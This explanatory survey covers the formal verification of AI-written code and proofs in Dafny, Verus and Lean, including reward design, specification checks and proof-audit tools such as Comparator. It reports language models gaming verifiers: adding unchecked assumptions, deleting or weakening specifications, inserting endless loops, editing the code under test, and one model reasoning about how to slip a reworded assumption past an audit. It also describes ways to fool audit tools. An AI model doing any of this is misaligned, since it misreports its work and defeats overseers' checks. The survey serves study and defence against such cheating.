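| Altered specification, even if the program verifies | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes what it should prove | −2 or lower |

An honest attempt earns credit for the proof obligations it meets. The environment counts the obligations of each type, such as postconditions and array bounds, before the model starts work. If N is the number of obligations of one type and e is the number of failures, that type scores

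max(0, N − e) / N

The credit is a weighted average over the types. Suppose a task has two postconditions and four safety conditions, and the two types have weights of 1 and 0.5. A program that fails one of each scores 0.5 on postconditions and 0.75 on safety conditions, for an average of (0.5 + 0.375) / 1.5, or about 0.58. The number of conditions of each type stays fixed, so a model cannot improve its score by adding trivial obligations, such as a loop invariant of "true".

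Partial credit also helps with Tan's problem of groups in which every program fails. A pass-or-fail reward gives every program in such a group the same score, whereas partial credit can still favour the one that comes closest to a proof. Unlike Tan's 0.1 reward, it does not reward programs merely for compiling.

One training episode shows why the penalty for a false proof has to be large. The model detected that the task's specification was impossible to satisfy, then added an unchecked assumption that led the verifier to report every obligation as proved. The audit caught the assumption, and the model received a heavy penalty. On its next turn, it reasoned about whether a differently worded assumption would pass the audit. Ma and colleagues set the penalty large enough that submitting nothing scores better than submitting such a proof.

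The researchers trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to write both code and proofs, with help from a second model trained only to write proofs. The share of held-out tasks it solved from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. With a pass-or-fail reward and otherwise identical settings, it reached 71.0%. The difference was much smaller when the model only had to supply missing proof steps for correct code, at 76.7% against 75.2%. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers reported whichever version of each model did best on the held-out tasks.

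By the end of training, the 35B model's audit failures on the Dafny tasks had fallen to nearly zero. This shows that the model had largely stopped tampering with specifications, but not that the specifications were good, because the audit treats the original specifications as correct. For example, a program that returned 0 for Tan's packing problem would leave the specification unchanged, meet every obligation and earn the maximum score of 3.

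Results on another set of tasks, SWE-Proof, show the gap between producing a verified program and fixing the real problem. Each task takes a reported problem in a real Python project and asks for a separate, verified program that captures the required behaviour. Training raised the model's success rate on the held-out tasks from 56.3% to 100%. In a further experiment, the model also had to repair the project itself and pass hidden tests. The best rate for verified programs was 88.1%, but only 72.5% of the repairs passed. Training improved both rates, and the repair rate had started at 59.6%.

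### When the model writes the specification

The specification can't be frozen when the model's job is to write it. Huang and colleagues trained models to add specifications to existing Dafny programs. Verification alone would reward the trivial postcondition "ensures true", so they tested whether each specification rejected wrong outputs.

They run the program on various inputs, record the outputs, and have a language model change them to plausible wrong ones. For a function that finds the largest number in an array, the correct output for the input 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 is 5, and the wrong outputs include 3, 14 (the sum) and 100. For an empty array, the function returns −1, and one wrong output is 99.

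If a specification covers only non-empty arrays and requires the result to be at least as large as every element, it rejects 3 but accepts the other three wrong outputs. If it also requires the result to be an element of the array, it rejects every wrong output except 99.

Half of the reward depends on the share of wrong outputs rejected:

reward = 0.05 (readable code) + 0.15 (compiles) + 0.30 (verifies) + 0.50 × share rejected

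A specification receives the last part of the reward only if Dafny has verified the program against it. Trivial specifications and programs that use "assume" receive nothing. Without this rule, "ensures true" would earn 0.50 for compiling and verifying, while a serious specification that compiled but failed verification would earn only 0.20.

Both main parts of the reward were necessary. In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the credit for rejecting wrong outputs lowered the share rejected from 22.2% to 19.1%. Removing the verification requirement instead raised that share to 29.4%, but the model had learned to write strict specifications that Dafny could not prove, so fewer programs verified than before reinforcement learning began.

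This reward also avoids a limit of comparing each specification with a reference, as Yan and colleagues did. In one example, a function searches a list for an item with a given name. The reference specification did not restrict when the function may report that the item is missing, and it rejected only 2 of 8 wrong outputs. A model trained by comparison with references wrote a stronger specification that rejected 5, but training did not reward further improvement once the specification had surpassed the reference. The model trained on wrong outputs wrote the complete specification, which rejected all 8.

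Most specifications were still far from complete. On a harder set of programs, the specifications that the largest model (7 billion parameters) wrote on its first attempt rejected 24.3% of wrong outputs, up from 18.2% before this training. Only 10.4% of its attempts verified. The method also treats the program's behaviour as correct. If the function for finding the largest number returned the smallest, a specification that required the smallest would earn the full reward.

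## Checking a specification against what was intended

To catch a specification that copies a program's mistake, someone has to compare the specification with the user's intent, which no checker has access to.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, put the difficulty in symbols. They write ψ for a formal specification, η for the request in ordinary language, and ⟦ ⟧ for the set of input–output pairs that each one allows. The specification is correct if

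⟦ψ⟧ = ⟦η⟧

A solver can often decide whether two formal specifications allow the same pairs, because both are formulas, but it cannot decide whether this equation holds, because only the user knows what belongs in ⟦η⟧. A certificate of strength doesn't show whether it holds either.

A machine can compare several versions of the same intent, such as a description, a set of tests and a formal specification. If two versions contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but versions that agree may still share a mistake.

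### What a stated rule is worth

*The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on AI-written code, argues that a complete formal specification of a real application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) gives some idea of what that work could gain. This is the study in which Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known logic bugs, with and without a statement of the rule that the code broke. The bugs came from the SQLite database and three libraries that handle images or compressed data, and the researchers tried four methods:

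| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the code | 11 | 20 |
| Arguing informally that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 2 |

Symbolic execution analyses a program with symbols in place of actual inputs and uses a solver to find inputs that would cause a violation. With the rules, the model found 13 bugs while reading the code for this method, but the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two.

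According to Help Net Security, the model got credit for a bug only if it submitted an input on which the faulty and repaired versions behaved differently. It could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each of three runs per bug, so it could have found some of these inputs by luck, but the poor results from fuzzing suggest that this was rare.

Informal proofs gained the most from the rules. An argument that code is correct has to start from a definition of "correct", and a model that infers this definition from faulty code may arrive at one that the faulty code satisfies.

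The comparison probably overstates how much developers would gain by writing rules in advance. The researchers supplied the rule they knew the code broke. A developer doesn't know which rule that is, and would have to write many rules that the code already follows.

Newer models are also better at working out the rules themselves. Without being told the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs when reviewing the code, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found fifteen. Memory may explain some of the improvement, since Opus 5 and later models could recall at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed through 2024 without seeing any code. But of the nine bugs that no model recalled, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five.

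An inferred rule can be wrong. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025), an agent inferred rules from code and documentation, and as a result it reported Easter dates as bugs when the maintainers had intended them.

People can sometimes state an important rule briefly. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* gives the main one for part of a blockchain design: any transaction the network accepts must be able to pay at least its fees when it runs. Anyone who knows the system can agree or disagree with that sentence. But the proof, which took four person-weeks in 2025, is about a Rocq version of the sentence, and somebody still has to check that the two mean the same thing.

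### Showing people examples

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) argues that the user has to check the specification, because nobody else knows what was intended. It proposes a formal language close enough to English for non-programmers to read. The paper also raises the remaining risk that users will approve a specification they have misread.

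Concrete examples avoid the formula altogether. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system in which a language model writes several candidate programs along with some tests. TiCoder picks tests on which the candidates disagree and asks the user whether each expected output is right. For the request "Find the shared elements from two lists", it asked two questions:

- Should 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 give 2, 3? The user said yes.
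- Should 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 give 2, 2? The user said no.

The second answer shows that the user wants each shared element only once, so TiCoder discards the candidates that keep repeats. In a study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 40% of AI-written programs without TiCoder and 84% with it. The study was small and used benchmark exercises, so the gain on large programs could be quite different.

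Approved examples can also test a formal specification, which should accept the approved output and reject altered versions of it. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for a similar task and expert reviewers had labelled strong. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists and none to occur twice in the result. If the approved output is 2, 3, changing it to an empty list shows that the specification is too weak, because the empty list satisfies both requirements.

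The repaired specification requires an element to be in the result exactly when it occurs in both lists. It accepts 3, 2 as well as 2, 3, so it is still weak, and only the user can say whether the order matters.

TiCoder asks the user a question only when its candidate programs behave differently. If every candidate implemented "remove duplicates" as keeping one copy of each number, TiCoder would not ask about the other reading. Lahiri also notes that generating enough different candidates takes a lot of computation for large pieces of code.

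### Comparing code, annotations and documentation

Another system, Clover (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), uses six checks to compare three versions of the intent without asking anyone. The versions are a program, its annotations (the precondition and postcondition) and its docstring, a short description in English.

The first check is ordinary verification, in which Dafny proves that the code meets the annotations. In each of the other five, GPT-4 gets only one of the three versions and reconstructs another. For a function that finds the largest number in an array, GPT-4 might get only the docstring "Returns the maximum value m present in the array a." It writes new annotations, and Dafny tries to prove them equivalent to the originals. If the original annotations had required only that m is at least as large as every element, the proof would fail, because those annotations would also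 allow a number that is not in the array.

Clover compares two programs by running both on five inputs, and compares two docstrings by asking GPT-4 whether they describe the same behaviour. It accepts the program only if all six checks pass.

Sun and colleagues tested Clover on 60 textbook programs and four faulty variants of each. Dafny had verified all 240 variants, but Clover rejected every one. It accepted 45 of the correct programs when each check had one attempt, and 52 when each had ten. Of 33 programs from an existing collection, it accepted 24, all correct, and rejected nine, six of which were faulty.

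Comparing docstrings was the weakest part. GPT-4 usually noticed a contradiction but often missed an omission. In one group of 60 variants, Sun and colleagues weakened the annotations and the docstring together and left the code unchanged. With ten attempts, the check that turns annotations into a docstring rejected only 4 of these programs, while the check that turns code into a docstring rejected 43, because the code still contained the missing information.

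Clover therefore had at least one unaltered version in every faulty program. Sun and colleagues left out cases where all three versions were wrong in the same way, and they acknowledged that Clover cannot detect an edge case that all three miss. They expected such misses to be rare and had not seen any in their experiments. But if one model writes all three versions from a vague request, a single misreading could affect all of them.

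The six checks also aren't independent pieces of evidence. If they were, about 59% of the correct programs would have passed all six on the first attempt, based on each check's acceptance rate. The actual figure was 75%, because programs that were easy for one check tended to be easy for the others.

### Proving that a test contradicts the task

Clover accepts a program when its checks find agreement. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) looks for a conflict between a task and its tests before a coding agent starts work, and tries to prove it exists. It is designed for tasks like those of Zhong and colleagues, where a program can pass the tests only by violating the written instructions.

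One of their tasks concerns a date format in Django that should print every year with four digits, so that year 1 becomes 0001. Someone has altered a test to require 001. SpecGuard handles it in four steps:

1. An AI agent reads the task description and the code, but not the tests. It writes a specification in Lean as a function that converts any year to text and adds zeros until it has four digits.
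2. A second agent translates the tests into Lean without judging or repairing them. The altered test becomes a demand for "001".
3. A third agent writes a connector, which passes year 1 to the specification and compares the result with the demand. The connector may not use the demanded answer to construct the input.
4. Lean calculates that the specification gives "0001", and its kernel checks a proof that at least one test fails.

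If f stands for any possible program, the conclusion is

¬∃f ( Spec(f) ∧ Test(f) )

No program can satisfy both the specification and the tests. Proving this in Lean is simple because the specification gives exactly one output for each input. Any program that agrees with it must print 0001 and fail the test.

This kind of specification is strong by construction, which could be a problem when the description allows several answers. The first agent has to choose one, so a test that expects another acceptable answer would appear to conflict with the specification.

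SpecGuard can also return "no conflict" or "inconclusive". A "no conflict" result does not prove that a correct program exists. In one SymPy task, the description was about stacking matrices, but the altered test was about multiplying them. The specification did not cover multiplication, so SpecGuard rightly returned "inconclusive". In the main experiment, 51 of the 349 altered tests concerned behaviour that the description did not mention.

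### Detection rates and false alarms

Biyani and Dvijotham ran SpecGuard on 349 tasks from SWE-bench, each in its original form and with an altered test. They measured false alarms on the original tasks and everything else on the altered ones. In the table, "certified" conflicts have a Lean proof, while the rest of the detected ones have only a disagreement observed by running the specification. The last row is a simpler method, in which GPT-5.6 Sol judged each task five times and the majority decided:

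| Method and model | Detected | Certified | "No conflict" | Inconclusive | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard, Claude Fable 5 | 72.8% | 49.6% | 6.6% | 20.6% | 4.0% |
| SpecGuard, Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 47.0% | 4.3% | 25.2% | 3.4% |
| SpecGuard, Kimi K3 | 58.5% | 47.9% | 8.6% | 33.0% | 12.0% |
| SpecGuard, GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 51.1% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
| Majority vote, GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.2% | none | 39.8% | 0% | 2.3% |

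With the same model, voting detected slightly more conflicts than SpecGuard and raised fewer false alarms. Biyani and Dvijotham emphasise that SpecGuard wrongly cleared only 8.1% of the altered tasks, compared with 39.8% for voting. This advantage depends on what developers do with inconclusive results. If they let those tasks proceed, 43% of the conflicts get through. If they hold them back, they stop about 92% of the conflicts but also about 24% of the original tasks. SpecGuard cost $0.26 per task, compared with $0.84 for voting, and people can inspect the certificates it produces.

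False alarms matter more when conflicts are rare. Suppose 50 tasks out of 1,000 contain a conflict. At Fable 5's rates, SpecGuard would detect about 36 of them and raise about 38 false alarms, so roughly half its warnings would be wrong. Some of the experiment's false alarms may have been justified, though, because OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found many of the original tests faulty too.

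SpecGuard also ran on 22 real conflicts reported on GitHub in 2026. It detected nine (eight with a certificate), wrongly cleared one, and was inconclusive on twelve.

### What the certificate takes for granted

The Lean proof is about the two translations, Spec and Test. It applies to the original task only if both translations are faithful and the connector matches them up correctly. Biyani and Dvijotham state this condition, which Lean cannot check.

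An annotator with experience in Lean examined 60 certificates, 15 from each of four models, and judged 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious. All 30 from the two Claude models were faithful, compared with 12 from GPT-5.6 Sol and 10 from Kimi K3. The sample contained only certificates for real conflicts, so it does not show how often a false alarm comes with a certificate.

One bad certificate came from a task about saving a figure in Matplotlib, a plotting library. The altered test required an error where the description called for none. The specification had no way to represent an error, so the connector returned "false" for that test. SpecGuard gave the right verdict, but the proof would have succeeded whatever the test required, even if nobody had altered it.

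Connectors also caused most of SpecGuard's wrong verdicts. In an audit of 99 such verdicts, 69% of the errors arose in the connector, 20% in the specification and 8% in the translation of the tests. None came from Lean's proof checking. When the second agent could see the original test beside the altered one, GPT-5.6 Sol's certification rate rose from 51.1% to 67.0%. Developers would often have both versions when someone edits an existing test, but not when a new test is wrong from the start.

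Writing specifications was much less of a problem on small, self-contained tasks. On 187 tasks from Verina, Lean proved 180 of the generated specifications equivalent to human-written ones. Verina's specifications describe single functions, whereas a SWE-bench task can depend on how a large framework behaves.

### When two versions share a mistake

SpecGuard's first agent doesn't see the tests, so it cannot copy an error from them. But in each run, the same model served as all three agents. If the model misread the description and the test in the same way, the translations would agree and SpecGuard could miss the conflict. A mistake in only one translation can produce a false alarm.

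Dai and colleagues show that voting among specifications can select a wrong one when several share the same mistake. One task asks for the largest position at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Positions start at 0, so the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3 should give 1. Qwen3.6-Flash, a small model, wrote 30 formal specifications for this task. Five were correct, but eight had the same mistake of always allowing −1 as well as the correct answer. Voting selects the specification with the most equivalent copies, which in this case was the one with that mistake.

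Requiring two attempts to agree would not have solved this. If outcomes occur at the same rates as in the first 30 attempts, the probability that two new attempts are both correct is (5/30)², or about 2.8%, and the probability that both make the common mistake is (8/30)², or about 7.1%. Two agreeing attempts would then be about two and a half times as likely to share this mistake as to be correct.

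Dai and colleagues found that when both specifications in a pair were wrong, they were equivalent 25.2% of the time on HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, and 10.1% of the time on LiveCodeBench, which has harder problems. These are averages over GPT-5.4 mini and two settings of Qwen3.6-Flash, with each model compared only with itself.

One way to check a specification against what was intended is to have the model express the same intent in two differently structured languages. The model first writes ten draft specifications. A program cuts the drafts into fragments and builds two small languages from them, choosing the cuts so that every draft has a different structure in each language. The model then writes ten new specifications in each language, and the system accepts one only if a solver proves it equivalent to one in the other language.

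This reduced the coincidence rate from 25.2% to 21.9% on HumanEval+ and from 10.1% to 5.7% on LiveCodeBench. The accepted specifications improved more. Depending on the model and benchmark, 38% to 76% of them were correct on average, compared with 11% to 51% for voting. Dai and colleagues had no reference specifications, so they counted a specification as correct if it rejected every faulty program they tried and did not reject any known correct output, even if the solver left up to a fifth of those outputs undecided.

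The method also accepted far fewer specifications than voting did. It accepted one for 29.8% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 8.8% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, compared with 73.3% and 48.8% for voting. But only 39.2% and 13.0% of the tasks had any correct draft, so voting must often have accepted a wrong specification where it should have accepted none.

Even with two languages, many of the accepted specifications were wrong. The specifications that allowed the known correct outputs rejected nearly all the faulty programs (98.6% on HumanEval+ and 96.2% on LiveCodeBench), which suggests that most of the wrong specifications rejected a correct output. A correct program would fail verification against such a specification, but a program based on the same misreading could pass.

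Using a different model for the second version might reduce shared mistakes further, but neither SpecGuard's experiments nor those of Dai and colleagues tested this. Dai and colleagues cite earlier work in which different models also made correlated errors, so two models from different companies may be less independent than they seem.

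## Unproved assumptions inside an accepted proof

Even when a specification matches the user's intent exactly, a proof of it can be worthless, because proof languages let users assume statements without proving them. In the formula for a verdict, these statements are part of the assumptions G. A model that cannot find a proof can add the missing step to G. It can also make the task easier by changing the precondition P, the postcondition Q or the program M. In each case the checker works correctly, but the proof it accepts is for a different claim from the one the user requested.

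### Assumptions that people make on purpose

People seldom write a long proof in order. They state the lemmas they expect to need, leave the proofs of those lemmas for later, and check whether the main argument works. In Lean, "sorry" marks a missing proof. The American Institute of Mathematics has a list of open problems, each stated as a formal theorem with "sorry" in place of a proof.

Programs also call code that a verifier cannot analyse, such as parts of the operating system. In Verus, a programmer can mark a function "external_body", and Verus then accepts its postcondition without examining its code.

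Finally, every proof has to start from something. Lean has three standard axioms, which The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes as benign:

- "propext" makes two propositions equal if each implies the other.
- "Quot.sound" makes equivalent objects equal. Someone who builds fractions from pairs of numbers can use it to make 1/2 and 2/4 the same fraction.
- "Classical.choice" picks an element from any type that is known to have one.

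Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues (2025), in *MINIF2F-DAFNY*, needed many more assumptions. They translated 488 mathematics problems, many of them from competitions, into Dafny, which has little mathematics built in. They declared 81 definitions as axioms and at first also assumed 160 supporting lemmas without proof. They have since proved 128 of those lemmas. Dafny proved 58 automatically, and a language model wrote proofs for the other 70, which Dafny then checked.

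### How one false assumption proves everything

The axioms for logarithms in that collection show how easily an honest assumption can go wrong. As the paper prints them, they include two statements about the logarithm of x to the base b:

- It is positive exactly when x is greater than 1.
- If x and b are positive and b is not 1, it equals log x / log b.

The first axiom is true only for bases above 1. For x = 2 and b = 1/2, it makes the result positive. The second axiom makes the result log 2 / log(1/2), which is negative because the axioms for the ordinary logarithm make log positive for inputs above 1 and negative for inputs between 0 and 1. The axioms therefore contradict each other.

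Contradictory assumptions about logarithms can also let through false claims that have nothing to do with logarithms. A counterexample has to satisfy all the assumptions, and no values satisfy contradictory ones, so Dafny's solver can never find a counterexample to any claim. A proof that mentioned the logarithm of 2 to the base ½ could then "prove" that 0 = 1, or that a function returning an empty list sorts its input. Proof assistants such as Lean include the same principle as a rule of logic, which says that any statement follows from a contradiction.

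Bakšys and colleagues report no proof that used this contradiction, and a model would probably have to look for it to use it. They had checked their axioms against standard definitions and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, so careful review does not reliably catch such mistakes.

A true assumption can also be harmful. If a proof assumes the statement it was supposed to establish, it gives no reason to believe that statement.

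### What models do when they cannot find a proof

*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (2026) describes VeruSyn, a system in which language models wrote 6.9 million verified Rust programs as training data. The models, especially the smaller ones, tended to cheat, and the paper shows three examples.

One function had to report whether every number in a list is below a threshold. The model's code goes through the list, returns "false" at the first number that is too large, and returns "true" if it reaches the end. Just before the final return, the model inserted an "assume" stating the conclusion, that every number in the list is below the threshold. An actual proof would have needed a loop invariant stating that every number examined so far is below the threshold. This code happens to be correct, but Verus would have accepted the same "assume" after a loop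 that examined nothing.

The markers "admit", "axiom" and "external_body" have similar effects. If a model put "external_body" on a sorting function, the function could return an empty list and Verus would still assume its postcondition. An axiom lets a model state any lemma it needs and use it without proof.

The most common way of cheating was to change the specification. In the second example, the model had to prove that a set containing exactly the whole numbers from 0 up to, but not including, some bound is finite and that its size equals the bound. The model deleted the keyword "ensures", which separates a lemma's assumptions from its conclusions. Both conclusions then became assumptions, which left nothing to prove.

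Even a small change to a specification can make it trivial to prove. One problem in the collection by Bakšys and colleagues comes from the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad and asks for a proof that the greatest common divisor of 21n + 4 and 14n + 3 is 1 for every positive whole number n. A model could strengthen the precondition by adding n = 1, so that it only has to check 25 and 17. Or it could weaken the postcondition to require only that the greatest common divisor be at least 1, which is true of any two positive whole numbers.

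In the third Verus example, a function had to return the largest number seen so far at each position in a list. The model added no assumptions and left the specification unchanged, but it placed an endless loop just before the line that returns the result. Verus treated every claim about the result as proved because the program never reaches that line. Anyone who ran the function would have noticed that it never finished.

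A model can also edit the program it is supposed to verify. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) gives an example in which a model was supposed only to add invariants to existing Dafny code. The original code sets a position b to a + 1 and then moves it through an array of length n. The model changed the starting value to a, so its proof does not apply to the original code. The model may have made the change because its invariant, a ≤ b ≤ n, has to be true before the loop's first pass, and starting at a + 1 would break that invariant when a equals n.

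In Lean, the simplest shortcut is to leave the placeholder "sorry" in the proof. This normally produces a warning, but Kudryashov and Rute (2025), on the Lean community's forum, discuss a case where it didn't. A DeepSeek model seemed to have found a bug that hid the gap. Its unfinished proof passed in the editor, in an ordinary build, and in lean4checker, a tool that rechecks the proofs Lean has stored. The bug had kept Lean from storing the theorem, so lean4checker never checked it.

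### Comparing the answer with the task

Most of these changes are easy to detect if the original task is still available. VeruSyn's checker parses the original program and the model's answer into syntax trees, which represent the code's structure without its layout. It then computes a short fingerprint (a hash) of each function's specification and rejects the answer if a function is missing or any fingerprint has changed.

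A second check finds every assumption marker in both versions and rejects the answer if the model has added any. Markers in the original can stay, because a programmer may have had a good reason for them. Neither check would detect an endless loop, but Verus's developers have since required every loop to have a "decreases" clause. The clause names a quantity that shrinks on every pass, which proves that the loop ends.

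Comparing specifications would also miss the changed loop start. Changing the code is acceptable if someone wants any program that meets a strong specification, but not if they want to know whether the existing code is correct, because the proof is then about different code.

DafnyPro checks that a model has not changed a program's code while adding invariants to it. Models usually output the whole program with the invariants in place, because it is hard to describe separately where each one belongs. DafnyPro uses Dafny's parser to remove the annotations from the model's answer, and requires what remains to be identical to the original code. If it is not, DafnyPro discards the answer and the model tries again.

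Bakšys and colleagues use slightly looser rules for their mathematics problems:

- The preconditions must match the original exactly.
- The model may add postconditions but not remove or weaken any.
- The answer may not contain "assume" or declare an axiom.
- Dafny must report no errors or warnings in the answer itself.

Extra postconditions are safe because a lemma that proves more than the original also proves the original. Removing a precondition would also be safe, since the lemma would cover more cases, but the rules forbid it. When the validator rejects an answer, it lists the faulty clauses so that the model can correct them.

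None of these rules would catch a proof that used the contradictory logarithm axioms. Those axioms are in the supporting library, where the validator allows them, so a model could exploit them without adding any assumptions. Checks for new assumptions depend on the existing ones being consistent.

A simpler check has already failed in practice. DafnyBench, the collection of human-written Dafny programs, came with scripts for detecting cheating. Bakšys and colleagues found that these scripts let through strengthened preconditions, weakened postconditions and unsound axioms. Banerjee and colleagues also found that the scripts missed some changes to the code. The two papers share two authors, so they are not fully independent, but the weakness is easy to explain, since ad hoc scripts miss unusual cases that a real parser handles.

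Crude processing had also damaged the tasks. The benchmark's developers had created it by removing the annotations from working programs, and 70 of the 782 programs no longer compiled. Banerjee and colleagues repaired all 70 with their parser-based method. This alone raised the share of programs that two Claude models could verify by almost four percentage points. The faulty scripts could therefore make a model look better or worse than it was.

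### How often models do this

There are few measurements of how often models cheat in this way. VeruSyn's models wrote 14.7 million distinct programs, of which 7.7 million passed, but the paper does not separate cheating from ordinary failure among the rest. It reports only that without the filter, models trained on the results would cheat more and more. Banerjee and colleagues write that cheating led to overestimates in earlier work, but they do not say by how much. Bakšys and colleagues give no rate either.

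The clearest figure still comes from the integrity audit by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, which 10% to 45% of submissions failed at the start of training. This range applies to particular open models on tasks that required them to return the whole program, and some of the altered specifications may have been copying errors. Even so, it is high enough that a raw verification rate means little unless someone has compared the answers with the tasks.

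### Fixing the statement before reading the proof

Lean's developers have turned these precautions into a standard procedure. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may be designed to trick the user or the system. It classes unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious. This is sensible whatever the model intended, because a search for anything that passes the checks can find a trick as easily as a proof.

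In *Cheating detection in Lean*, Baliuka (2023) described the problem on the Lean forum three years before it became a practical one. In the example, someone who wants a prize for proving the Riemann hypothesis sends a file that may be millions of lines long, with a very short second file that states the hypothesis and cites the long file as its proof. Baliuka asked how the sender could cheat and how anyone could find out without opening the long file.

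To start the audit, the reviewer states the theorem in a separate "challenge" file, with "sorry" in place of a proof, using only definitions from trusted libraries. The American Institute of Mathematics's list already has almost this form. The person or model proving the theorem then supplies a "solution" file with the same theorem and a real proof.

The separate file matters because a theorem's text does not fix its meaning. A solution could import a file that changes what a familiar name or symbol refers to without changing how the theorem looks. Compiling the solution first is also unsafe, because a Lean file can run arbitrary code while Lean builds it, and a malicious one could alter the challenge.

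If the statement to be proved is fixed, nobody can quietly strengthen a precondition or weaken a postcondition. But the reviewer may have written the wrong statement, and the proof may still depend on unproved assumptions.

### Listing the axioms

Lean's editor shows a double blue tick beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. The tick covers only the steps in that theorem's own proof. If the proof cites a lemma from another file, and the lemma's proof is "sorry", the tick still appears.

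The command "#print axioms" follows these citations all the way down and lists every axiom that the theorem depends on. The reviewer compares the list with the three standard ones:

| Axioms in the list | What it means |
|---|---|
| Only propext, Quot.sound and Classical.choice, or fewer | No gaps and no added axioms |
| sorryAx | The theorem, or something it cites, is unfinished |
| Lean.trustCompiler | Part of the proof is the result of running compiled code |
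| Anything else | Someone has added an axiom |

The third row is not necessarily a sign of cheating. Some statements are easiest to settle by a long calculation, and Lean can run the calculation as a compiled program and accept the answer. This is much faster than having the kernel check every step, but it adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base, along with any library annotation that replaces one function with a supposedly equivalent faster one. If the two functions are not equivalent, a user can prove something false.

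From version 4.29, Lean gives these axioms a different name for each theorem. Axiom Math's *verify proof*, the documentation for a proof-checking service, explains how to allow them all with a name pattern, but advises against doing so for untrusted code. An attacker could give a false axiom a name that matches the pattern.

Lean's "#print axioms" command lists the axioms a theorem depends on, but the list is only as reliable as the Lean process that prints it. In a Lean forum post, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard shows a theorem whose statement is "False" (Buzzard, 2023). Someone had found a way to make Lean accept it, and "#print axioms" reported that it did not depend on any axioms. Another post in the discussion points out that an external checker would detect the trick.

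### Rechecking the proof in a separate process

The next step is therefore to run the proof through the kernel again, away from the code that produced it. Lean4checker does part of this by passing the theorems and proofs that Lean saved during the build back to the kernel. This exposes theorems that a tactic or other helper program has added to Lean's records without a proof. But lean4checker relies on the saved files being correctly formatted, and an attacker could corrupt them. It also does not compare the theorem with a separate statement.

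Comparator covers both gaps. The Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), the nonprofit that develops Lean, created it for a series of mathematics competitions in which AI models submit Lean proofs. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package index, describes how it works:

1. It builds the challenge and the solution in a sandbox, which restricts what their code can do to the rest of the computer.
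2. It exports both to a simple data format.
3. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the theorem is the same in both files, along with every definition that the theorem's statement uses.
4. It checks that the proof uses only axioms on a list of permitted ones, normally the three standard ones.
5. It replays the whole solution through Lean's kernel. The user can also have nanoda, a separately written kernel, check it.

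The third step is stricter than a comparison of the visible clauses. In the Verus task about the largest number so far, the postcondition refers to a helper function that defines "largest". A model could change the helper without touching the postcondition. Comparator would reject the equivalent change in Lean, because the helper is one of the definitions the statement uses.

Comparator also looks for each required theorem by name, so a theorem that Lean never stored, like the one from the DeepSeek model, cannot pass. It rejects proofs that rely on compiled calculations because it cannot repeat those calculations. It therefore rejects some legitimate proofs about software, including those that use "bv_decide", a Lean tactic for reasoning about the bits in fixed-size numbers.

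Users must still trust Lean's logic, the kernel, the sandbox, comparator itself and the challenge file. A kernel bug could still let a false proof through, although the one Lean's developers fixed in July 2026 did not affect this procedure, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026).

### When the model also writes the program

So far the reviewer has written the complete statement. In many programming tasks, however, the model has to supply the program as well as the proof. The challenge file then contains a gap, called a definition hole, where the program belongs. Comparator checks that the model's definition has the right name and type and uses only permitted axioms, but it cannot check whether the definition is sensible.

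Reservoir gives an example where the model must define a proposition and prove it equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The reviewer expects the model to define the proposition as "true" or "false", which would settle the question. But the model can define it as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. The documentation says that a reviewer, possibly a human, must always check such definitions separately.

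When a program fills the hole, the theorem about the hole is the program's specification. The audit prevents changes to that specification but does not improve it, so a useless program that satisfies a weak specification still passes every step.

For programs, SafeVerify, a similar tool, also rejects functions marked "partial" or "unsafe", because an endless loop could otherwise satisfy a required type without ever producing a result. The Verus model used much the same trick. According to Reservoir, SafeVerify does not look for annotations such as "implemented_by", which make Lean run different code from the code in the proof.

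### Auditing millions of lines

In 2026 this procedure made it possible to audit two proofs that were far too long to read, without anyone having to understand all their steps. Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has about 13 million lines, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with Claude has about 17 million. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the team built the entire Fermat proof as one project, which would have failed if the final theorem had depended on "sorry" or on anything beyond the three standard axioms. Comparator then confirmed that the theorem matched the one in a reference file that imports only Mathlib, and replayed the whole proof through Lean's kernel. Nanoda also accepted the proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026)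 reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, found that the five main theorems rest only on the three axioms. Two separate comparison tools confirmed that the statement was the one already in Mathlib.

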